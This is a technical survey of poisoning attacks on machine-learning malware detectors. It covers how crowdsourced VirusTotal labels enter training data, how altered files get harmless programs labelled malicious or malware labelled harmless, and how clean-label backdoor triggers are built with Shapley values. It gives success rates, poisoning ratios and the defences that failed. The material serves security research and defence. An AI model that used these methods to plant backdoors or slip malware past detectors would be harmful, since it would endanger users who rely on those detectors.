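# Poisoned training data in AI-based security tools, and the risk when many vendors share one source

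## How security tools learn from shared samples and labels

Malware detectors classify files as malicious or harmless. The oldest kind compares each file with signatures, which are digests or byte patterns from known malware. Many products now also use machine learning. The vendor gathers many files, labels each one, and fits a statistical model that can classify files nobody has examined. Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Attackers can poison malware detectors because vendors get some of their training data from outside, often from services where anyone can upload a file. If several vendors use the same service, the same bad data can reach all of them. A poisoned detector may still score well on tests despite having a blind spot, meaning a specific file, malware family or pattern that it misses.

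### From a public upload to a working detector

A customer who has doubts about a freelance developer's small Windows invoicing program might upload it to VirusTotal, a labelling service that runs many vendors' scanners on a file and shares their results. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service uses over 70 scanners and gives the basic results to the submitter and to the scanning partners, who use them to improve their own systems. Premium customers may get the file itself. VirusTotal says this exchange dates from the start of the service, when users received a report from several scanners and antivirus companies received new malware samples in return.

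Each scanner is one vendor's antivirus engine. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts 76 engines from 72 vendors. An engine may combine signatures with static analysis, which examines a file without running it, and dynamic analysis, which runs the file in an isolated environment. Outsiders get the verdict and perhaps a malware name, but not the reasons for the verdict.

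VirusTotal reports each engine's verdict and a count of engines in each category, but no single overall verdict. The user has to decide what the counts mean, as Bragança, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) stress in *MH-1M*, a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps. Users usually set a detection threshold, t, and treat a file as malicious if at least t engines flag it. *MH-1M* uses t = 4. Most research papers that label files through VirusTotal set such a threshold, according to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), though values as high as 40 are rare.

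Suppose one engine out of 70 flags the invoicing program. With a threshold of four, the program enters the training set as harmless. A stricter dataset builder, who accepts a file as harmless only if no engine flags it, would exclude it. In *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) surveyed 115 academic papers that use VirusTotal and noted that such disagreement between engines is common.

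Threshold labels can be wrong even without an attacker. *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware drawn from experts' technical reports, includes samples, from a family called Gigabud, that no engine detected. Any rule that counts detections would label those samples harmless. Raising the threshold does not fix these errors. It makes the malicious label more trustworthy, but *LAMDA* (2025), another Android dataset, shows that it also excludes a substantial share of potentially malicious files.

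Verdicts also change as vendors update their engines. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) therefore collected each file's report within 24 hours of its first submission and again at least 90 days later, and made sure that every apparently harmless file had a fresh scan at least 30 days after submission. They found 6,315 files that no engine had flagged at first but that later met their standard for malware, so anyone who labelled those files on the first day would have got them all wrong. Fresh scans are slow to obtain, however. Bragança and colleagues needed up to three requests per app, and could process fewer than 200 apps a day with a single VirusTotal access key. Their earlier tool had relied on stored results, some of them years old.

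Once the invoicing program's label is settled, feature extraction turns the program into a row of numbers. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), a widely used dataset of Windows programs, records eight groups of features for each file. Five come from the file's structure: general properties (such as size), header fields, imported functions, exported functions, and the names and sizes of sections. The other three are a count of each byte value, a measure of how random the bytes look in different parts of the file, and statistics on readable text. Because programs import different numbers of functions, a technique called feature hashing fits such lists into a fixed number of slots. The newest version of the format yields 2,568 numbers per file.

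Training then adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model gives each file a score, and the vendor picks a cut-off that keeps false alarms rare. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of harmless files, the baseline model of Joyce and colleagues caught 94.48% of the malware in their test set. That model is a set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. A commercial vendor would then ship its trained model to customers' machines, where it would classify new files before they run.

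A malware classifier does not stay accurate for long. *BODMAS*, by Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues, tested classifiers trained on older public data month by month on files from October 2019 to September 2020. It used the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of malware caught) with precision (the share of alarms that are correct). A classifier trained on EMBER data from 2017 and 2018 scored 98.62% on files from its own period and 92.14% on those from September 2020. One trained on a much larger dataset fell less, from 98.79% to 95.70%. New malware families cause much of this decline, which is known as concept drift. Retraining on recent files corrects it, so vendors have to keep collecting them, and an attacker who missed one round of training can try again at the next.

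### Why vendors need outside data

One reason is volume. Harang and Rudd (2020), in *SOREL-20M*, put the training sets of commercial malware models at tens to hundreds of millions of samples. The other reason is variety, which is harder to cover for harmless software than for malware. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, point to programs that companies write for their own use, the many versions of popular software, and the different compilers that can build the same source code. A detector trained on too little of this variety will raise false alarms on ordinary programs such as the invoicing tool.

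Malware circulates freely. VirusShare, a public archive, held more than 41 million malicious files and no harmless ones when Joyce and colleagues wrote. Anderson and Roth explain that copyright is the main obstacle to an equivalent archive of harmless programs. Researchers can get these programs through paid services but may not pass them on. Public datasets therefore contain only the features of harmless files, and a vendor that wants the files themselves must get them from its customers, other companies, or a service that receives many uploads.

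Severi and colleagues, two of whom were at the security company FireEye when they worked on the study, describe the resulting commercial pipeline. The vendor acquires labelled files in bulk from platforms that accept public submissions, adds a small set of files vetted by its own staff, extracts features and trains a model. Checking the incoming files by hand would require specialists and special tools, and there are too many files for this to be practical. Large vendors also collect malware from their customers' machines and exchange files with each other under sharing agreements, so how much they rely on public uploads probably varies a good deal between companies.

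### The main public datasets

Four datasets of Windows programs recur in the research on poisoning, and their labelling rules differ more than their similar formats suggest.

| Dataset | Period of the malware | Malicious files | Harmless files | Labelling rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER (first release) | 2017 | 400,000 | 400,000 (and 300,000 unlabelled) | Malicious: more than 40 engines. Harmless: none | Anderson and Roth |
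| SOREL-20M | January 2017 to April 2019 | 9,962,820 | 9,762,177 | One label from several external and internal sources | Harang and Rudd |
| BODMAS | August 2019 to September 2020 | 57,293 | 77,142 | Files from a security company's own database | Yang and colleagues |
| EMBER2024 | September 2023 to December 2024 | 1,622,315 | 1,616,000 | Malicious: at least five engines without known ties. Harmless: none after a re-scan | Joyce and colleagues |

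EMBER leaves out every file that between one and 40 engines flagged as malicious. Those are the doubtful cases, and Anderson and Roth concede that the remaining dataset is relatively easy to classify. EMBER2024 lowers the threshold for malware to five engines but counts only engines without known business ties to one another, since products that license the same technology do not give independent results. It also covers six file formats, including Android apps and PDF documents.

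SOREL-20M came from the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs. Sophos AI's *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020) describes the labels as an aggregate of external sources and Sophos's own, but doesn't give the formula for combining them. BODMAS uses antivirus verdicts mostly to name malware families; analysts assigned only about 1% of those names by hand.

Labels stay in use for years. *EXE-Bench*, a July 2026 comparison of Windows malware detectors, trains all its models on 749,986 files from the first EMBER release. An error in the 2017 verdicts on those files would still be in the models' training data.

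### Which products train on such data

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the labels used for several research detectors to VirusTotal. Researchers have trained or tested EMBER's baseline model, MalConv and MalConv2 (two neural networks that read raw bytes) on the EMBER dataset, whose labels are based on VirusTotal verdicts. MalGraph's developers computed labels for their detector, which represents a program as a graph, directly from VirusTotal reports.

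Much less is public about commercial practice. VirusTotal says its partners use scan results to improve their systems, which is good evidence that verdicts flow back into products. But it names no product and does not say that partners train models on the results, which they could equally use to write signatures or correct false alarms. Severi and colleagues describe vendors buying crowdsourced files in similarly general terms. Sophos calls SOREL-20M a production-scale dataset but does not say in its announcement whether the detector it sells learned from the same files. The evidence supports the claim that vendors commonly use shared samples and verdicts, but outsiders cannot use it to work out how much a given product depends on them.

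### Poisoning and its three aims

An attacker who wants malware to pass as harmless can either alter the malware until a finished detector accepts it, or poison the training data beforehand so that the vendor builds a faulty detector. Many papers, including that of Severi and colleagues, use "evasion" only for the first method. Here it means that malware is classified as harmless, whichever method the attacker uses. Poisoning takes more work at the start, but one successful poisoning can work for many pieces of malware and, where vendors share data, against more than one product.

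Severi and colleagues distinguish three aims of poisoning. Availability poisoning makes the model less accurate overall. Targeted poisoning makes it misclassify one chosen file. This can include making a harmless program look malicious, which Yang and colleagues call defamation in their 2026 paper. The third aim is a backdoor, a learned rule that produces the attacker's chosen output whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. The attacker has to plant the rule in the training data and later put the trigger into the malware.

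All three aims have the same mathematical form, a two-level optimisation. Let D be the clean training set and P the set of poisoned samples, where each sample is a pair (x, y) of a file and its label. Let θ be the model's adjustable parameters. The loss ℓ(θ; x, y) is a penalty that grows as the model's output for x moves away from y.

```
Attacker:  choose P to minimise  A(θ_P)
Vendor:    θ_P = the θ that minimises  Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)  over all (x, y) in D ∪ P
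Limit:     |P| / (|D| + |P|) ≤ ρ
```

The vendor's line describes ordinary training, done in good faith on whatever data arrived. The attacker's line builds on that training. The attacker cannot set θ directly and can only choose P, expecting that training will then produce the desired θ. The function A expresses the attacker's aim.

- For general degradation, A is the average loss on ordinary files with a minus sign in front, so that minimising A makes the model worse.
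- For one chosen malicious file x*, A is ℓ(θ_P; x*, harmless), which is small when the model calls x* harmless.
- For a backdoor with trigger τ, A is the average of ℓ(θ_P; x + τ, harmless) over many malicious files x, where x + τ is the file with the trigger in it.

An attacker with either of the last two aims also wants to stay hidden, and can add the average loss on ordinary files to A as a penalty. Severi and colleagues describe the ideal backdoor similarly. If F is the clean model and F_b the backdoored one, then F_b(X) = F(X) on clean inputs X. On inputs with the trigger, F_b gives the attacker's answer and F gives the correct one. Practical attacks approximate the best P, because finding it exactly would require a full training run for every candidate, which is rarely feasible.

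The general formula leaves out a restriction in malware detection, where the attacker supplies the file x but the engines and the threshold determine its label y. Apart from tampering with a dataset after its publication, the attacker therefore has two options. In label manipulation, the attacker submits files that receive the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the files are labeled correctly, but the attacker chooses or designs them to harm the model trained on them.

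### Why good accuracy can hide a blind spot

Two quantities describe a poisoning experiment. The attack success rate is the share of target inputs that the poisoned model gets wrong in the way the attacker intended. The poisoning ratio is the number of poisoned samples divided by the total number of training samples, |P| / (|D| + |P|) in the notation above. Researchers may count poisoned samples per target or in total. In the largest setting of Yang and colleagues' 2026 experiment, for example, the ratio was 0.06% for each target but 3.711% for all 60 targets together.

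Neither quantity appears in a vendor's routine tests, which measure performance on a large and varied set of files. Suppose such a set holds 24,000 malicious files, about the size of the malware test set in that experiment, and a clean detector catches 23,520 of them, a recall of 98%. An attacker then poisons the training data so that the next version misses 30 chosen files that the old one caught. The attack success rate is 100%, but the new version still catches 23,490 files, so recall drops by 0.125 percentage points to 97.875%. If the test set also holds 24,000 harmless files, overall accuracy drops by half as much.

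Nobody would investigate a change that small, because scores vary by more than that without an attacker. In the *BODMAS* tests, the EMBER-trained classifier scored 93.43% in February 2020 and 97.76% in June. The 2026 experiment supports the calculation. The poisoned models misclassified most of the chosen targets, but average F1 on clean files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points.

Detectors also have blind spots that arise naturally, and average scores hide these just as well. The general classifier of Joyce and colleagues scored 0.9971 on their ordinary test set, where 1 means it separated malware from harmless files perfectly. When they replaced the ordinary malware with the 6,315 files that every engine had missed at first, the score dropped to 0.5722. Some of that drop is an artefact, because this measure falls when malware is scarce in the test. But the classifier still scored 0.8992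 on a test with even less malware, 2,709 files from families absent from the training data, so most of the difference must come from the files themselves.

The 30 files in the example were at least part of the test set. An attacker's next piece of malware usually is not, because it does not exist yet when the vendor runs the test. Clean test files also do not contain a backdoor's trigger. In both cases, poisoning can leave the measured recall unchanged.

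## Making the labelling service give the wrong label

An attacker can upload any file to VirusTotal but cannot choose its label, which depends on the engines' verdicts and the dataset builder's threshold. Severi and colleagues (2021) wrote that labels from several independent engines "would be impossible for an attacker to control", and that this made attacks with correctly labelled files a "de-facto necessity". Two research teams have since tried to manipulate the labels. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes AndroVenom, a method that gets malicious labels for harmless Android apps. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Bi-Iocane, which does the same for harmless Windows programs and also tries to get harmless labels for malware.

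### Why a small change can flip the label

A signature-based engine raises an alarm on a single match, whatever the rest of the file contains. A learned detector uses features of the whole file, which a few changed bytes hardly affect. In EMBER's count of byte values, for instance, changing one byte lowers one of 256 counts by one and raises another by one.

Suppose someone submits a copy of the invoicing program that contains an inactive fragment of known malware. Several engines recognise the fragment and flag the copy, although its features are almost the same as the original's. A vendor that trains its detector on the copy therefore teaches it to classify files with features like the original's as malicious. Conversely, if a small change to a piece of malware removes what the engines look for, a detector trained on the changed file can learn to classify similar malware as safe.

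In symbols, let a(x) be the label that the engines give to file x, and φ(x) the row of features that the detector sees. The attacker needs an altered file x′ for which

```
a(x′) ≠ a(x)    and    φ(x′) ≈ φ(x)
```

If the engines were right about x, then a(x′) is the wrong label for x. Because x and x′ have nearly the same features, the training loss on the pair (x′, a(x′)) is close to the loss on x with that wrong label, so training that reduces the first loss also reduces the second.

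One altered copy may not be enough, since correctly labelled files with similar features counteract it. In a simplified detector, the score for a file x is the share of malicious labels among the training files near x. If 20 correctly labelled malware samples lie near x and the attacker adds k copies labelled harmless, the score is 20/(20 + k), which drops below one half once k exceeds 20. Real detectors do not average labels this simply, but the example shows why more copies make the attack stronger and why files with quite different features are still classified correctly.

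Evidence that engines can be this easy to mislead predates the 2021 assumption. In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) worked out the approximate byte patterns behind the verdicts of one open-source and four commercial scanners, then put those patterns into harmless Windows programs. Of 1,147 patterns, 784 (68%) still set off the scanner, though the share ranged from 23% to 95% between products. Several patterns matched text strings or traces of packing software that had little to do with what the malware did. Wressnegger and colleagues also describe a 2014 incident in which Microsoft's scanner mistook the Bitcoin blockchain file for malware because it contained the signature of an old virus. It is unclear whether anyone put the signature there on purpose.

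The same study found that only 5.2% of the patterns fully overlapped with another vendor's, so a fragment that triggers one engine will often not trigger the others. This favours consensus labels, because to change a label that depends on many engines, an attacker has to find something that many of them detect, or combine several changes in one file.

### Harmless Android apps with malicious labels

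Lan and colleagues chose the first option. They took harmless apps and added a small file that many engines already recognise as malicious, placing it in a part of the app that common feature extractors ignore. The altered apps still did nothing harmful. When the researchers uploaded 160 of them to VirusTotal, engines flagged every one, with an average of 13 detections out of 62. The paper's introduction gives an average of 20, which does not match this result. As a control, the researchers submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without the added file, and no engine flagged any of them. VirusTotal later deleted the 160 altered apps at the researchers' request.

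Whether 13 detections produce a malicious label depends on the dataset builder's rule. Of the 93 papers whose labelling method Zhu and colleagues could establish, 82 used a threshold, and 50 of those accepted a single detection as proof of malware. The altered apps would pass that test and the threshold of four in *MH-1M*. They would meet the standard of Joyce and colleagues if at least five of the 13 engines had no known ties to one another. Anderson and Roth's requirement of more than 40 detections would have kept them out of the first EMBER release.

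For the training experiments, the researchers simulated the false labels instead of obtaining them through uploads. They used about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, and three feature extractors. Drebin lists permissions, calls to system functions and network addresses. MaMaDroid records how likely one type of call is to follow another, and MalScan measures how central each function is in the app's network of calls. The untargeted version of the attack gave malicious labels to randomly chosen harmless apps in the training set. The table gives the percentage of malware each detector caught when its cut-off allowed 0.1% false alarms.

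| Features and model | No poison | 1% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 60.1 | 56.9 | 39.7 | 23.4 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2 | 83.9 | 76.8 | 71.8 |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9 | 43.3 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0 | 56.4 | 50.1 | 40.8 |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8 | 66.0 | 62.8 | 56.2 |

Lan and colleagues summarise the result as a 15% loss of performance at 1% poison, which is worse than most of their own figures. The losses at that level ranged from 1.3 to 11.6 percentage points, and the largest was for a neural network whose recall already varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points. When the cut-off allowed 1% false alarms, no detector lost more than two points. Losses were larger in a preliminary experiment with only 800 training apps, where the neural network lost 20.4 points. So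 1% poison can seriously damage a fragile detector, but it barely affected the boosted trees, the best detector in the comparison.

The targeted version instead causes false alarms on one chosen harmless app and does not help any malware get through. The researchers added five slightly different copies of TikTok, labelled as malicious, to the training set, for a poisoning ratio of 0.015%. With the cut-off at 1% false alarms, four of the five detectors then flagged the genuine TikTok app in every run, and the neural network did so in 80% of runs. Recall on other apps hardly changed.

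At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is closer to what a vendor would want, the results varied much more. The five copies still worked in 90% of runs against MaMaDroid and 80% against MalScan. They never worked against the boosted trees, which took 500 copies to fool in every run, and the linear model withstood even 1,000. The experiment covered only one app, and the researchers made the copies by editing rows of features, without building working apps. The results are good evidence that a handful of mislabelled near-copies can fool some detectors, but the 0.015% figure is not a general estimate of how much poisoned data an attack needs.

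A filter that compared each training sample's label with those of its nearest neighbours gave little reliable protection, probably because the mislabelled copies were each other's neighbours. On clean data, it also cut the MalScan detector's recall from 66.8% to 18.5% at the stricter cut-off.

Another limit of AndroVenom, according to Yang and colleagues, is that it needs a part of the app that engines scan but the detector ignores. A detector that read this part could learn to link the wrong label to the added file instead of to the app. Lan and colleagues found no prominent research detector for Android that reads this part, but commercial products may differ.

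### Windows programs, in both directions

Bi-Iocane can work even if the detector reads the changed bytes, as long as those bytes have little influence compared with the rest of the file. To test this, Yang and colleagues assembled 241,070 Windows files, about half of them malicious, and ran 13 antivirus engines on their own machines. They trained eight detectors that between them used six types of features: summary statistics, raw bytes, file structure, instruction sequences, graphs of the program, and images made from the file's bytes.

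The researchers first measured how often they could flip a single engine's verdict. On average, an engine labelled 90.96% of the altered malware harmless after changes to roughly nine bytes in a million. Microsoft Defender had the lowest rate, at 82.75%. Ten of the engines also flagged an average of 85.96% of the altered harmless programs as malicious. The researchers found no effective alteration for the remaining three.

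To test the poisoning, the researchers chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless files as targets. They added between five and 100 altered, wrongly labelled copies of each to the training set, retrained every detector from scratch, and tested it on the original files. The labels came from Microsoft Defender alone in one setting and from all 13 engines in the other, where a file counted as harmless only if no engine flagged it. The last two columns split the 13-engine result by type of error.

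| Copies per target | Poisoning ratio per target | Poisoning ratio, all 60 targets | Success, Defender labels | Success, 13-engine labels | Malware missed (13 engines) | False alarms (13 engines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.220% | 64.58% | 56.25% | 54.17% | 58.33% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.404% | 79.79% | 70.42% | 69.58% | 71.25% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.955% | 90.63% | 82.08% | 83.73% | 80.42% |
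| 50 | 0.030% | 1.874% | 94.79% | 83.33% | 85.41% | 81.25% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.711% | 97.92% | 92.08% | 96.66% | 87.50% |

The 92.08% in the bottom row is the paper's main result, an average over the eight detectors with 3.7% poison in the training set. The researchers also targeted single files, which shows the effect of a small poison ratio without the other 59 targets. One target was WannaCry, the ransomware that spread worldwide in 2017. With five copies and 13-engine labels, four of the eight detectors classified it as harmless, and with 100 copies all eight did. The other target was the main scanning process of Kaspersky's antivirus product. Six detectors flagged it as malware after five copies, and all eight did after 100.

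The attack worked against detectors that use different types of features, but its success varied widely between them when there were few copies. With five copies per target, it succeeded 85.00% of the time against one of the image-based detectors and 23.33% against the other. Adding more copies did not always help. Success against MalConv2, one of the raw-byte networks, was 96.67% with 25 copies, 70.00% with 50 and 86.67% with 100. The drop between 25 and 50 copies represents 16 of the 60 target files. Chance in training evidently affects the results, so small differences between the detectors mean little.

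The poisoning barely changed the detectors' overall accuracy, so accuracy gave almost no sign of the attack. The average F1 score was 97.43% for the clean detectors and 97.37% when all 60 targets were poisoned under 13-engine labels. No detector lost more than about half a percentage point in any setting.

Yang and colleagues then tried six published defences on the most heavily poisoned training sets. The strongest defence, which judges training files by their loss, left an average attack success rate of 82.14% under 13-engine labels, though the paper's figures for the individual detectors average 82.9%. Five of the six defences work as filters, and each removed the most suspicious 5% of files from each class. Poison made up less than 5% of each class, so a filter that ranked the files correctly could have removed all of it. The filters failed because the altered copies looked too much like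 ordinary files.

An experiment without false labels had a much weaker effect. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, altered harmless and malicious Windows files to confuse a detector, then replaced genuine training files of the same class with them. They aimed for general damage and had no particular target. Their small clean model caught 62.44% of malware at a 1% false alarm rate. After they poisoned 10% of the training set, it caught between 59.58% and 63.84%, depending on the program that altered the files, so some poisoned models did better than the clean one. When they combined files from all the programs in a larger training set, altered harmless files reduced detection by one to two points more than altered malware did. The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but they fit the explanation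 above that a few copies do a lot of damage when they surround one target and carry the wrong label.

### From an upload to a training set

These success rates all assume that the poison is already in the training data. Yang and colleagues put it there themselves, and they say their results depend on a victim collecting the attacker's files. Lan and colleagues also simulated this step. The victim in their scenario is whoever trains a separate detector on the labels. They do not assume that antivirus vendors retrain their main engines on VirusTotal submissions.

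The attack would be weaker if a vendor collected only some of the submitted files. If an attacker submitted 100 copies per target and the vendor's sampling kept one in 20, five would reach the training set. Based on the table, average success would drop from 92% to 56%, and probably further in a larger training set with more correctly labelled files near the target.

EMBER2024 shows what real sampling can involve. Joyce and colleagues sorted each week's new submissions by file type and label, discarded files with unclear labels, and drew the rest at random up to a fixed number, such as 15,000 harmless and 15,000 malicious 32-bit Windows programs. They also skipped any file that closely resembled one already chosen from that week. Bi-Iocane depends on close copies, so this rule might leave very few of them in any one week, though it does not compare files across weeks. Joyce and colleagues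 also required a later re-scan for harmless labels, which would be a further obstacle because the engines might by then recognise the altered malware. Yang and colleagues say they have not tested the attack against duplicate filtering or re-scans, so how well it would work against them is unknown.

Something like the first step has happened outside a laboratory. An entry in the AI vulnerability database AVID (2023), which credits McAfee's threat researchers, describes mutated variants of one ransomware family on VirusTotal. All had the same compile time and some would not run, yet they counted as members of the family. The case shows that someone could get many artificial variants into the service with malicious labels. The entry gives no evidence that a detector was trained on them or made errors because of them.

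### How far an attacker controls the label

Yang and colleagues also submitted their 60 altered targets to VirusTotal. Harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 25.90, enough for a malicious label under most thresholds in use. Altered malware fell from 52.40 detections to 29.43, which any common rule would still label as malware. The strict rule of the first EMBER release would instead have excluded such a file as doubtful, so the detector would have lost a correct training example but not gained a mislabelled one.

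The usual labelling rules make it easier to get a harmless program labelled malicious than to get malware labelled harmless. For a malicious label, an attacker needs only enough engines to flag the program to meet the threshold, which in many papers is one. For a harmless label, the attacker has to avoid detection by nearly every engine, or by all of them under rules such as EMBER2024's. The sources of the files can add to the difference. Researchers who study Android often take their harmless apps from the Google Play store and only their malware from VirusTotal, as Lan and colleagues describe. An altered harmless app with a malicious label can enter such a collection, but malware labelled harmless can't unless it also gets into the store.

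Flipping every engine's label is hard, as a rough calculation shows. If an attacker could flip each engine's label in 91% of cases, the average in the Windows experiment, and the engines were independent, the attacker would flip all 13 for about 29% of malware samples. For 70 engines, the figure would be about 0.1%. The 92.08% success rate doesn't account for this difficulty, because it covers only targets whose labels the researchers had already managed to flip.

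However, engines are not independent, which helps the attacker. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines with highly correlated or even identical verdicts, and others whose verdicts seemed to follow a competitor's. The VirusTotal test fits this pattern, because the researchers had studied only 13 engines but the altered malware lost about 23 detections on average, so at least ten other engines must have changed their verdicts. The true chance of evading all 70 is therefore probably higher than 0.1%, but nobody has measured it. Yang and colleagues estimate that changes aimed at 70 engines would affect only about 0.063% of a file's bytes, but they accept that this does not prove the attack would work.

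The 2021 assumption is therefore wrong for harmless software. Attackers can get a consensus of real engines to label it malicious, and both teams did so on VirusTotal. For malware, the assumption fails when a dataset builder relies on a single engine, and it failed for the selected targets in the 13-engine test. Some research does rely on single-engine labels. For example, several detectors have used the Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge, a dataset that takes its labels from one vendor. No published result shows an attacker reliably getting the full set of engines on VirusTotal to label malware as harmless. Severi and colleagues were concerned with attackers who want their malware to pass. Their argument still holds for a vendor that accepts files as harmless only when no engine flags them. Attackers facing such a vendor have more reason to submit files that really are harmless and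 let the engines label them correctly.

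## Hidden triggers in correctly labelled files

An attacker can plant a backdoor using only correctly labelled files. The attacker gives a few hundred harmless programs the same unusual combination of features, called the trigger, and uploads them. Antivirus engines correctly label the programs harmless. Because the trigger hardly ever occurs in malware, a detector trained on these files learns to treat it as evidence that a file is safe, and later lets through malware that contains it. No training example contradicts this rule, because such malware does not yet exist when the vendor trains the model.

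### How a few files move the boundary

Severi and colleagues attribute the effect to density. The poisoned files form a cluster, and training bends the boundary between harmless and malicious files around it. This happens most easily when the cluster is dense and few other files are nearby.

A hypothetical detector uses two features. The first, s, runs from 0 to 10 and measures how much a program resembles known malware. The second, v, is an incidental property that equals 1 in a few files and 0 in the rest. The training set holds 1,000 harmless files with s below 5 and 1,000 malicious files with s above 5. Only three of the malicious files have v = 1, with s values of 6, 7 and 8. The clean detector flags every file with s above 5 and ignores v.

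The attacker now adds 20 files with v = 1 and s between 6 and 8. These programs look odd but are harmless. The poisoning ratio is 20/2,020, or about 1%. Training can leave the boundary where it is or move it only for files with v = 1.

| Boundary for files with v = 1 | Poisoned files wrongly flagged | Malicious files missed | Errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 5 (unchanged) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
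| s = 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A detector that minimises errors moves the boundary. It still catches new malware with s = 7.5 and v = 0, but misses the same malware when v = 1. Accuracy on the original 2,000 files drops by only 0.15 percentage points.

The attack would fail if v = 1 were common in malware. With 200 malicious files in the same range, moving the boundary would cause 200 errors to avoid 20. It would also fail if the poisoned files had s = 2, because the old boundary already classifies such files correctly. Real detectors minimise a smooth loss that also depends on confidence, so ordinary harmless files still have an effect, but a weaker one. Malware with s = 9 is caught even with the trigger.

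Real detectors use thousands of features, and most combinations of feature values never occur in any file. *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian et al., 2023) describes an attack designed around combinations that few or no files have.

### Finding the features that matter

The version of EMBER that Severi and colleagues used has 2,351 features, and an attacker has to know which of them influence the detector. To identify them, the researchers used Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory and divide a model's output among its features. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added.

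Suppose a model's score for a file is −1 when it receives neither of two features, A and B, +1 when it receives only A, 0 when it receives only B, and +4 when it receives both. A adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 3. B adds 1 or 3, so its value is 2. The two values add up to 5, the whole rise from −1 to +4. In a malware detector, a positive value moves the score towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "harmless". Adding up a feature's values over many files, ignoring their signs, shows how much any kind of model relies on that feature. Exact calculation takes too long for most models with many features, so software such as SHAP, which Severi and colleagues used, often estimates the values.

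The researchers then had to choose values for the selected features. Rare values give the trigger the most influence because few other files have them, but they also make it stand out. Combinations of values that already occur in harmless software are harder to notice, but the trigger may then need more poisoned files or more features to work.

The main experiments used 600,000 labelled training files from EMBER and two detectors, a set of boosted decision trees and a four-layer neural network. In the easiest setting, the attacker knew the model and all its training data and could change any feature. The table shows the attack success rate for one kind of trigger, as a percentage of the malware that the clean detector had caught. In this dataset, 1% poison is 6,000 files.

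| Detector | Features in the trigger | 0.25% poison | 0.5% poison | 1% poison | 2% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 4 | 34.1 | 44.1 | 59.7 | 79.9 |
| Decision trees | 8 | 69.1 | 89.9 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Decision trees | 16 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Neural network | 16 | – | 79.0 | 63.2 | 46.2 |
| Neural network | 32 | – | 86.8 | 79.6 | 71.7 |
| Neural network | 128 | – | 97.6 | 98.3 | 97.2 |

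More poison and a larger trigger both made the attack on the decision trees more successful. For the neural network, the size of the trigger mattered more, and with 16 or 32 features, extra poison weakened the attack. Extra poison did not weaken triggers that imitated common combinations. With 16 features, these succeeded 88% to 89% of the time at all three poison levels. Accuracy on clean files changed by about 0.1 percentage points or less on average for the trees, and stayed close to its original level for the network.

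Severi and colleagues then tested attackers who knew less. Limiting the attacker to 20% of the training data changed the success rate against the trees by about four points. An attacker who could not examine the trees, and designed a 16-feature trigger on the neural network instead, still cut the trees' accuracy on malware with the trigger by 82.3% when 1% of the training data was poisoned. But every version of the attacker knew which features the detector used, which is a reasonable assumption for research detectors with published formats and a much stronger one for a commercial product.

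### When the files have to keep working

These success rates come from editing rows of numbers, but an attacker has to edit programs. Most EMBER features are hashed, which makes them very hard to control by editing a file. Severi and colleagues could edit 35 directly, and only 17 of those independently of the others. When they used these 17 features and poisoned 1% of the training data, the attack succeeded 15% to 59% of the time in their tests of defences, depending on the detector and the type of trigger. Triggers that imitated harmless software succeeded least often, at 15% to 17%.

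For each detector, the researchers also tried to alter 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs, then ran the altered files in an isolated environment. With the trigger designed for the decision trees, 75 of the harmless programs could be altered, and all 75 still behaved harmlessly. Only 47 of the malicious programs could be altered and still did something malicious. Most failures occurred because a file was already too large for the trigger. Two commercial antivirus engines did not change their verdict on any of the harmless programs, so the labels would have stayed correct.

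The method also worked on other file types, with somewhat more poison. On 10,000 PDFs, 1.5% poison gave a success rate of about 79%. On the Drebin collection of Android apps, where the researchers changed only an app's declared hardware and permissions, 2% poison gave a success rate of 57%.

In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) tested an attack meant to protect one piece of malware at a time. Their trigger was a change that any Windows program can carry without affecting how it runs. For each of 23,400 targets from 234 malware families, they added the trigger to the harmless training files that most resembled the target, then measured how much poisoned data they needed to bring detection down to a given level.

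| Detection rate of the target | Poison needed, decision trees | Poison needed, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| 0% | 8.7% | 7.5% |

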